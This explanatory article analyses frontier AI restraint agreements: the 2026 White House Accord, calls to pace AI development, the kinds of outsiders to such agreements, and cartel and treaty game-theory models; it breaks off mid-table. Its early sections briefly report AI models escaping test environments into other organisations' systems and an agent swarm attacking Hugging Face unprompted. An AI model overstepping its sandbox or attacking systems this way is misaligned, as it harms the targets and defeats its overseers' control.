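# Actors Left Out of Frontier AI Restraint Agreements

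## Restraint agreements in AI and who is outside them

A restraint agreement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment by developers or states to limit the speed, scale or manner of building or releasing AI systems. It binds only those who accept it. Other developers may carry on as before, so the agreement's effect depends partly on what they do.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed an agreement of this kind, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers usually keep the term for systems far beyond human ability. Leaders of several other companies attended the same White House lunch but did not sign.

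### The White House Accord

The six signatories, as Mascellino (2026) lists them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Their text concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time, and a frontier model is one at or close to that level. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

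1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions (its "alignment"), both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problem.
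3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and oversees the repairs.

Mascellino connects the words about hacking with recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had reported tests in which models reached beyond the environment built for them.

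Very little compels the companies to keep these commitments. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, found no penalties or timeline in the text. Trump called it "morally binding". In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories say "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and promise to carry them out either way. They also promise to meet and agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is not yet a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two audits may measure different things.

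The accord's origins help to explain its mildness. According to reports in Semafor and Politico, summarised by Stan, Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped to gather support. The first version therefore came from one of the companies that would have to follow the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted something "the whole industry could come to".

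Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, also names Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir among the guests who did not sign. A missing signature does not prove a refusal, since an executive may never have been offered the text to sign. Nvidia's signature also calls for some caution, because none of the accord's four layers covers its main business. It can keep every promise in the accord and still sell chips to developers who have promised nothing.

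Nine weeks later, on 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the same six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, which had signed the accord. Reuters, carried by CNA, reported the deadlines they settled. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance. That wording does not make the review a duty, and the accord itself stayed "nonbinding", according to the Semafor report quoted by Political Wire in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The controls must monitor models around "critical areas", but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*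 that nobody had yet fully defined those areas. An auditor hired in December would therefore start work before the company had settled the standards for the audit.

### Two calls to pace the frontier

The accord does not call for companies to slow down. Two other 2026 documents address speed directly, and both use the word "pacing", which means deliberately advancing the frontier more slowly than is possible, but without stopping.

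The earlier of the two is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July by more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A later version, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, has 1,324 names. The signers write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they do, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society might want "the option to buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

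The request is deliberately modest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who endorses it, reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a call to prepare mechanisms rather than to change the pace now. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that OpenAI's reply put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Some signers wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that the laboratories should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

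Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any instruction to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

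- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its practices, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress (some forms of this, he notes, raise legal difficulties and need government support).
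- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due attention to checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Musk endorsed the essay but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is a different kind of restraint, because a company that builds a stronger model and keeps it in-house has still advanced the frontier and can use that model to build the next one. Withholding a release protects the public from misuse of the model but does not address the first of Amodei's two worries.

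Of the three documents, only the essay contains a plan to restrain the pace of development, and it is one man's proposal. Anthropic has taken on only the oversight part of it. The employees ask for the means to slow down later. The accord adds safeguards but does not limit speed; Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit may delay a product if it finds a fault, but none of the four layers requires training or release to wait for the repair. In May 2024, by contrast, sixteen companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

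Safeguards and pacing are connected, because a promise to go slower is hard to believe if nobody can check it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reported in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also read the accord as advocating similar steps for the whole industry, which is generous, because an external auditor who reviews a set of controls sees less than an evaluator who works among the staff. The essay also outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and impose a wider duty to pace. Amodei still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

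### Four ways of being outside

A party is a company or state that has accepted a restraint agreement, and an outsider is a developer or state not bound by it. The same actor can be a party to one agreement and an outsider to another. Outsiders differ in how they came to be outside, which affects what the parties can do about them.

Some actors are outside these agreements because they were never invited. Amodei addresses his second step to companies in democratic countries, which excludes Chinese developers by design, even if one were willing to accept the same limits. They could enter only in the third step, through their government. The accord also has only American signatories, and Zuckerberg presented it as a commitment by "every major American lab". In cases like these, the parties could reduce the number of outsiders by inviting them to join.

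Asking does not help with an actor that has already refused. Trump is the clearest example, since a plan for pacing among democracies needs the American government's support. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown and added that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump signed the accord in the same month, which is consistent with that refusal because its safeguards did not require the country to slow down. Romero also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which attacked the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. An editorial is weaker evidence of refusal than a president's own words, but it does show that a Chinese reader could see an offer of restraint as a competitive move. Microsoft and Amazon may have refused, or they may not have received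 an offer.

The third kind of outsider is a developer whom the rules exempt. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release, as PPC Land reported, and the review leaves out open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers of these models are outside the review because the people who wrote the rules excluded them, not because they refused to take part. The rules could be changed to include open-weight models, but a rule made after a model is published cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

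The last group is outsiders whom the parties do not know about. Publicly documented cases in AI are hard to find, but there is one from nuclear history. South Africa had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it secretly built six nuclear weapons. Other governments suspected it, but the programme was not confirmed until 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk disclosed it. By then South Africa had dismantled the weapons and joined the treaty. The members had therefore spent years judging the treaty's success with an incomplete list of nuclear powers. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if the parties decide how fast to develop AI based only on the rivals they know about.

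An actor outside an agreement can still behave like a party to it. Amodei has long hoped for this, and calls it a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds the dynamic appealing but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which induces others to race as well. The mechanism also works through recruits, customers and the press, so it has little influence on a state laboratory that competes for none of them.

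### Carrying on, cheating and hidden programmes

People who doubt that restraint can work often say that "someone will build it anyway". The phrase covers three problems with different remedies.

A developer that has not joined the accord breaks no promise by carrying on as before. If Amazon trains a frontier model next year without an external auditor, nobody has grounds to complain under the accord. The parties can try to persuade such a developer, pay it, obstruct it or protect themselves against it, but inspecting one another more closely will not help.

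A party defects when it breaches or withdraws from an agreement it has accepted. Meta would breach the accord if it let 31 December pass without hiring an auditor, even though the accord provides no punishment. The natural remedy for defection is inspection, which embedded evaluators are meant to provide. The annotations to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, a proposal for an international ban on superintelligence published on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the nuclear treaty, whereas North Korea had once been a member. North Korea therefore defected, while the other three were outsiders throughout.

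The hardest case is a party whose government runs a hidden programme. Suppose that a company slows down as promised while its government trains a stronger model in a laboratory unknown to the evaluators. Even a thorough audit of the company's computers will find no breach. A government that has signed nothing is an unknown outsider, while one that has signed is a defector whose breach no company audit can detect. The Soviet Union set a precedent when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme for about two decades, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. To detect such a programme, the parties need intelligence about states or a way to track the chips and electricity that large-scale training consumes.

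"China will not join" and "China will join and cheat" are both common objections to pacing, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and confusing them does practical harm in arguments about China. How far behind Chinese developers are and how fast they move matter if China stays out, while if it joins, the main issue is whether the other parties could detect a breach in time to respond. Amodei allows for both possibilities. He favours talks with Beijing, whose early results include a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and wants to keep export controls, which slow Chinese developers whether or not their government signs an agreement.

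### How much an outsider can undo

The employees said they were acting through governments because competitive pressure keeps any single laboratory from slowing down alone, and Axios gave the same explanation in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An agreement among the leading laboratories removes some of that pressure, but pressure from everyone else remains.

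How much outsiders matter depends on what the restraint is meant to achieve. Amodei argues that the danger would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment. Suppose that the parties could reach such a level in one year at full speed but agree to take three. If no outsider gets there first, the world gains two years. If an outsider gets there after two years, the gain is only one year. If it gets there after thirteen months, the gain is a single month, and the outsider also takes the lead. These figures assume that the outsider keeps the same speed when the leaders slow down. It might speed up by taking on staff or customers that the parties have lost, or slow down because it has fewer new methods to copy.

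The accord's safeguards are less vulnerable to what outsiders do. If an auditor at Google finds a fault that would have let a model break into a hospital's computers, and Google repairs it, the hospital is safer from that model whatever Amazon does. Outsiders' models may still threaten the hospital, which reduces the benefit but does not eliminate it.

At the other extreme, the superintelligence treaty proposal compares the creation of even one superintelligence by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a single successful outsider can undo everything, however well the parties behave. Amodei's position lies somewhere between. He wants to slow down on the condition that China does not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This condition assumes that they have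 a large enough lead to slow down without being overtaken, and a way of knowing when that lead is gone. Whether outsiders make restraint by the others pointless or only less effective depends on whether such a lead exists and who besides China could close it.

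## Why staying outside an agreement can pay

If slower development lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, everyone is safer, including competitors who have signed nothing and kept their customers. These competitors are free-riding, because they benefit from others' restraint without bearing the cost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes the same incentive in safety spending, where each actor benefits when others invest and would rather leave the spending to them.

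A developer can therefore believe the danger is real, want an agreement and still prefer to stay out of it. The economist George Stigler described the same behavior in company mergers in 1950, writing that a merger's promoter could expect each firm to offer "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Some agreements can survive free-riding, because a member who leaves may change what the others do. Economists have used this effect to work out how many members will stay.

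### Two tests from the study of cartels

The method comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). In the model, some firms in an industry form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price. The other firms sell at the same price and produce as much as they like, so an outsider always earns more than a member. A cartel seeks profit rather than safety, but as in a restraint agreement, only the members hold back while everyone in the industry benefits.

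It seems to follow that every member should leave. But a firm that leaves will produce more, which lowers the price. It must therefore compare its profit inside the present cartel with its profit outside a smaller one. This gives two tests for a cartel of *k* members:

- It is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving. A member must earn at least as much now as an outsider would earn beside a cartel of *k* − 1.
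- It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. An outsider must earn at least as much now as a member would earn in a cartel of *k* + 1.

A coalition that passes both tests is stable. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that with a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable cartel always exists. They start with a cartel of one firm and add firms for as long as an outsider would gain by joining. The process must end, because eventually either no outsider wants to join or every firm has joined. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because no single departure changes the price.

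The stable cartel may be very small. In the paper's numerical example, it has three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. In the model with ten firms, this cartel raises each member's profit by about 2 per cent and each outsider's by nearly 5 per cent. A cartel of all ten would raise every firm's profit by a third but would not be stable.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem in treaties, which no third party can enforce. In both of his models, treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. He gives a ten-country example in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Each country chooses how much pollution to cut, and treaty members make that choice together. Three countries sign, and a fourth would get 5,600 inside the treaty but 6,200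 outside it. The treaty raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

### Ten AI developers

A simpler model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) illustrates this with little arithmetic. Suppose there are ten identical AI developers, and each either restrains itself or carries on. One that restrains itself gives every developer, itself included, extra safety worth 1, but loses 3.5 through lost sales and delayed products. A developer would lose 2.5 overall by restraining itself alone, so none does. An agreement lets several restrain themselves together, and its members drop it if it leaves them worse off as a group.

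| Developers restraining | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

The agreement is stable with exactly four members. Three members would each lose by restraining themselves, even though the world would gain, so an agreement among three collapses. Four is the smallest group whose members gain. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and everybody would get 0. Each member gets 0.5 by staying, so none leaves. A fifth developer would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 outside, so it does not join.

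If all ten signed, each would get 6.5. But any one of them could leave and get 9, because the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by continuing. They might threaten to abandon the agreement if anyone left, but they would each lose 5.5 by carrying out the threat, and the leaver knows this.

The four members produce 40 per cent of what full cooperation would bring, but each of the six outsiders does eight times as well as each member. Every developer would therefore prefer to stay out while four others sign, and the model does not determine which four will. Barrett notes that if the developers decide one after another, the first to choose stay out and the last have to sign. A developer that can convincingly commit early to staying out leaves the burden to the rest.

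### Why large agreements may achieve little

In this model, the size of the stable agreement is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. A higher benefit therefore makes restraint more valuable but the stable agreement smaller. If each developer's restraint were worth 2 to everyone, two members would be enough, and the other eight would stay outside even though full cooperation would bring every developer 16.5. If it were worth only 0.36, the members of a nine-developer agreement would lose by restraining themselves, so the agreement would need all ten. All ten would sign, and each would gain 0.1.

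Barrett's main result is that a large self-enforcing agreement tends to form only when cooperation adds little. In one of his examples, 150 countries all sign a treaty, but each gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of only 1.

A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieves much. The White House Accord fits this pattern, since it places little burden on its six signatories and does not limit their speed. This does not show why they signed, and some might have adopted the controls anyway, because an audit also protects the company that commissions it. Full compliance would be equally hard to interpret. Barrett recounts that Chayes and Chayes argued that states generally keep treaties without the threat of sanctions, and that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states keep them because the treaties require little.

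A restraint can be valuable even when cooperation adds little to it. In Barrett's account, banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was so valuable that every industrial country would have done it alone. A treaty therefore added little among those countries. The Montreal Protocol's harder task was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving, partly through trade sanctions.

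The result assumes that the parties are identical, that each faces a yes-or-no choice, and that nobody can keep outsiders from enjoying the benefit. It also assumes that members can see what others do and can renegotiate at any time, but have no side payments, trade penalties or court to enforce their promises. Changing these assumptions can change the result a great deal. In work for FAO, Barrett compared four forms of cost and benefit and found stable agreements ranging from no countries to all of them. In all four cases, a treaty of this kind could do little to improve global well-being when there were many countries.

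It is reasonable to assume that no court can enforce an agreement between states, but not one between companies in the same country. This is partly why Barrett confines his theory to states. Firms that may lawfully cooperate can write a contract and sue whoever breaks it. A law that bound all American developers would stop them from free-riding on each other, but it would not stop foreign developers from free-riding.

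Whether an agreement is stable also depends on how the other members are assumed to react when one leaves. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such assumptions. Studies that use the two tests consider one departure at a time and typically find stable agreements of two to four countries. A rival approach assumes that any departure ends the whole agreement, which makes full membership stable. In the ten-developer case, a leaver's payoff would then fall from 6.5 to 0, but the nine others have no reason to carry out the threat to end the agreement.

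Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, whose work the review describes, take a position between these. In their model, a country deciding whether to leave predicts who else will leave after it. If the ten developers reason this way, a group of eight is stable, as well as a group of four. A developer that leaves a group of eight can expect others to follow until only four remain. It would then get 4, less than the 4.5 it gets as one of eight. Larger agreements are therefore possible if developers expect others to follow them out, though a group of nine or ten still loses members.

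Grabisch and colleagues also find that a charge for leaving can enlarge a stable coalition. In the ten-developer example, a developer gains 2.5 by leaving any group of five or more, so an exit charge above 2.5 would keep all ten in the agreement once they had joined. It would not make them join, because a developer that never signs does not pay it.

### Leakage

So far the outsiders have carried on at their old speed. Leakage is the part of the parties' restraint that is cancelled because outsiders speed up or because work, staff or customers move to them. Barrett mentions "trade leakage" in connection with the ozone treaty, where a ban among members could shift production to countries outside it. For AI there are at least four possible channels:

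- Outsiders may speed up. If the leaders slow down, second place becomes a chance at first place, and investors may pay for the attempt.
- Researchers who want to build the most capable models may move to a company that still allows it.
- Customers may buy a newer model elsewhere, and their payments then fund the outsider's next training run.
- Computing work may move. A party that trains less needs fewer rented chips, and the owner of the data centre can rent them to an outsider.

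Leakage can also be negative, if outsiders slow down because the leaders give them less to copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that leakage cancels 40 per cent of the benefit, so that each developer's restraint is worth 0.6 to everyone instead of 1. Five members would now each receive 3 but give up 3.5, so they would abandon the agreement. Six would each receive 3.6, a net gain of 0.1. A seventh developer would gain 0.7 by joining but 3.6 by staying out. The agreement now needs six members instead of four, yet all ten developers together gain only 15 instead of 26. If leakage reduced the benefit to 0.35, even an agreement of all ten would gain nothing.

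A fixed rate of leakage is unrealistic when everyone signs, because staff and customers then have no outsiders to move to. Suppose instead that each outsider cancels a tenth of the benefit. Six members are still needed, because the four developers outside again reduce it to 0.6. But if everyone signs, the full benefit returns and each developer gets 6.5. A developer that then left would still gain, but it would get 8.1 rather than the 9 it would get without leakage, because its departure would weaken the protection it hoped to enjoy without restraining itself. This kind of leakage makes the last few signatures more valuable, but it doesn't give the last few developers enough reason to sign.

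### Which outsiders matter

The example also assumes that each developer's restraint adds the same amount to everyone's safety. Greenhouse gases work roughly like this, since a tonne cut in one country does as much good as a tonne cut in another. If AI danger adds up in the same way, each outsider matters in proportion to its size, and no single outsider can ruin the agreement.

Other public goods depend on whoever contributes least. Caparrós and Finus study agreements about such goods in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (2020). In *The Corona-Pandemic* (2020), they argue that containing the coronavirus had this structure, with each country exposed to the weakest effort elsewhere. AI restraint would be similar if one reckless developer could cause a disaster for everyone.

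Suppose that each of the ten developers gains 10 if all restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not. Restraint still takes 3.5 from each developer that practises it. Full cooperation again leaves each with 6.5, but now it is stable, because a developer that leaves also destroys its own protection. Developers can no longer gain by free-riding, but they still have to trust each other. Restraint is worthwhile for a developer only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will hold back is above 35 per cent. If their choices are independent, it must be about 89 per cent sure of each one.

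People do not reliably solve this problem even in experiments. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) let players form an institution, which in theory should have made the best outcome the only one, but the players did not reach it.

Differences between developers make matters worse. According to Caparrós and Finus, identical players can coordinate their policies without an agreement, while unequal players need one and can make it work only with payments between them. If restraint costs one of the ten developers 11, perhaps because it expects unusually large profits, it carries on, and the others lose everything they hoped to gain. A payment of slightly more than 1 would change its mind. The other nine can easily afford that because they stand to gain 58.5 between them, but this also lets the holdout ask for far more. They cannot pay an outsider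 they do not know about.

People who see the danger this way tend to plan for force as well as persuasion. The treaty described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on preventing the spread of the means to build superintelligence. Its members would also act against any rogue builder, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

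But not every reckless developer is dangerous. A university group with a few hundred chips, for example, cannot train a frontier model. If the danger follows the frontier, the outsiders that matter are those at or near it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country in this way. The monthly chance of catastrophe rises with the capability of the models in use and with how fast developers increase that capability, and it falls as safety knowledge grows. The follower adds no danger until it has a model that can automate machine learning engineering. Three quarters of the total hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, which a developer at full speed crosses in about three months. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they show how concentrated the danger from outsiders could be.

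The three views imply different answers about whether an agreement needs Amazon, a Chinese laboratory six months behind the leaders, and the university group. If danger is the sum of every actor's contribution, the signatories should want all three to join but can do without any one of them. If danger depends on the most advanced models, they need the Chinese laboratory, and Amazon if it trains models near that level, but the university group's signature adds almost nothing. The university group is as important as the other two only if a disaster requires little computing power.

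An agreement among a few leading developers may cover most of the danger of losing control of a system more capable than any before it, since that danger arises at the frontier. It may cover steadily less of the danger that AI helps a terrorist make a pathogen. That requires a fixed level of skill, which more developers' models will reach each year, and a single model at that level without safeguards could be enough, even if it is years behind the best.

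### Few capable players and a shared danger

The treaty models may be too pessimistic for AI. Climate agreements involve nearly 200 countries, while few actors can build frontier models, and a catastrophe would hurt them all. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argue that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Gan cites this argument and says that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, adds that violations are easier to observe when there are few laboratories, though each deal still costs something to negotiate and verify.

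If only four developers can create the danger, rather than the ten in the earlier example, and the benefit and cost stay at 1 and 3.5, all four sign and no capable outsider is left. In Barrett's model, a two-player agreement that benefits both is always stable, because neither can leave and still enjoy the other's restraint.

With four capable developers, a larger stake can reduce participation when the benefit is between 2 and 3.5. At 2, only two developers sign, and the others do better by free-riding. Above 3.5, each developer restrains itself without any agreement, as the industrial countries would have done with ozone-destroying chemicals.

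This appears to contradict *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe. But that paper considers two sides, and the race starts again if one defects, so neither can leave and keep the benefit. Among ten developers, the others may keep to the agreement after one leaves, and a greater reduction in risk then also benefits free-riders more. The paper's argument therefore fits an agreement between two governments that control all their developers much better than one among companies.

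*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and suggests that an arms race would be so dangerous to both sides that fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough" once leaders understood the danger. Fear can work this way only if each side believes that its own restraint lowers the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how this can fail. If releasing a system brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each of two developers would lose 10, the one that releases it counts an expected loss of 2, although the two together face an expected loss of 4. As Kapelko summarises the model, the loss also does not affect the decision to race, because the leader and the follower suffer it equally. A developer gains no safety by holding back if its rival will take the same risk anyway.

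*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, reaches the opposite conclusion from Gan. It rates AI as far harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons, partly because the field is easier to enter. Part of this disagreement is about which danger to count. Low barriers to entry matter much more if any developer can cause the disaster than if only the few who can afford the largest training runs can.

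Even members of a small group may disagree about how much restraint is worth. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states may differ in how strongly they believe in the risks, and that their incentives may depend on how far the leader is ahead of the next state. In the example, every developer values restraint equally, but a real developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would put the benefit at zero and would not sign, however many others did.

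## How the strategic value of a capability changes the incentive to defect

In the ten-developer example, each developer gave up 3.5 by exercising restraint, regardless of what it was building. In practice, a developer that postpones a slightly better chatbot gives up less than one that postpones a lead in cyberwarfare. If restraint in the example had meant giving up more than 10, no agreement among the ten would have formed.

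Strategic value is what an actor gains, in military, political or commercial power, by having a capability before its rivals. A common argument holds that restraint gets harder to sustain as this value rises:

1. The more valuable a capability is, the more an actor gains by having it first.
2. An actor that holds back gives its rivals a better chance of having it first.
3. So the more valuable the capability, the stronger the temptation to break an agreement or to refuse to join one.

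According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a proposed ban on superintelligence in October 2025. It argued that a halt by America alone would give China an enormous advantage, and noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

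Both premises hold only under certain conditions, and the argument leaves out the danger of the race itself.

### What the loser misses

A capability gives countries a reason to race only to the extent that the winner can keep its value from the loser. A system that found a cure for cancer would be immensely valuable, but a country that got the cure second would still enjoy most of the benefit. By contrast, a system that could disable an enemy's air defences is worth most to a country whose enemy does not have it.

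Theorists therefore give this part of the value its own symbol. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls it enmity, and Roussel and colleagues call it the winner's advantage. In both models it ranges from 0, where nobody minds who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

People disagree about how large an advantage the winner of an AI race would gain. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a remark that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) quote in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whom Roussel and colleagues cite, doubt that the advantage would be decisive. There are good grounds for doubt, since a nuclear power that came second would still have its nuclear weapons and might steal or copy the winner's model. The winner would also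 need time to turn software into military force. These points reduce the winner's advantage but don't remove it, and a government can fear coming second without expecting total defeat.

### When a small lead decides the race

The second premise depends on how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this the decisiveness of a race and write it as *m*. In their model, each of two states has a level of performance, which is its research capability minus whatever it spends on safety. The chance that state 1 wins is

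e^(*m* × performance of 1) / [e^(*m* × performance of 1) + e^(*m* × performance of 2)]

If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 10 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. At low *m*, luck decides most of the race, so states gain little by cutting corners on safety and take care. As *m* rises and a small lead comes to decide the race, they cut corners, and the danger usually rises.

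The paper predicts that decisiveness will be low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and high once the path is clear, as happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long it would take to build one. Its spending on the project reached 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

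This history only loosely supports the model. The United States had entered the war in the meantime, which would have sped up the project anyway, and Teller's colleagues had shown that his fear was improbable. But the mechanism is plausible. If AI developers came to agree on exactly what it takes to build a much stronger system, holding back would become riskier for each of them, even if the system were worth no more than before.

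### Two states and a shared catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues add the danger to the calculation. In their model, two states are developing superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. One is the front-runner and the other the laggard, and the capability gap between them (Δ) helps to decide who wins. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer the catastrophe. If the laggard pauses, the front-runner does best to pause as well when

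*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P*(lose) − 1

The symbols mean the following:

- *C* is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. If *C* is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 0.7, a state that loses safely still gets 0.3.
- *s* is the chance that a state which races and wins keeps control. The authors set it at 0.85, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, on the basis of expert surveys.
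- *B* is the head start from racing. It equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is technological uncertainty. The term 1 − e^(−*B*) is 0 if racing gives no head start and approaches 1 if it gives a very large one.
- *P*(lose) is the front-runner's chance of losing if both states pause. It is one half when the states are level and falls as the gap grows.

Suppose the head-start term is 0.5 and *P*(lose) is 0.4. If the laggard pauses, racing raises the front-runner's chance of winning from 60 to 75 per cent, a gain worth 0.15 × *W*. Racing also gives it an 11 per cent chance of winning and then losing control, in which case it would lose *C* as well as the prize of 1. At *W* = 1, the gain equals the expected loss when *C* is 0.33. At *W* = 0.7, the threshold for *C* is below zero, so the front-runner pauses even if losing control would do it no harm beyond the lost prize.

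The laggard is harder to satisfy. Racing raises its chance of winning from 40 to 57 per cent and brings a catastrophe of its own making less than 9 per cent of the time. It gains more than the front-runner and risks less, so at *W* = 1 it keeps to a pause only if *C* is at least 1. Each state also has a higher threshold for pausing while the other races. Together, the four thresholds give these results:

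| What the two states do | *C* when *W* = 1 | *C* when *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each races whatever the other does | below 0.33 | never |
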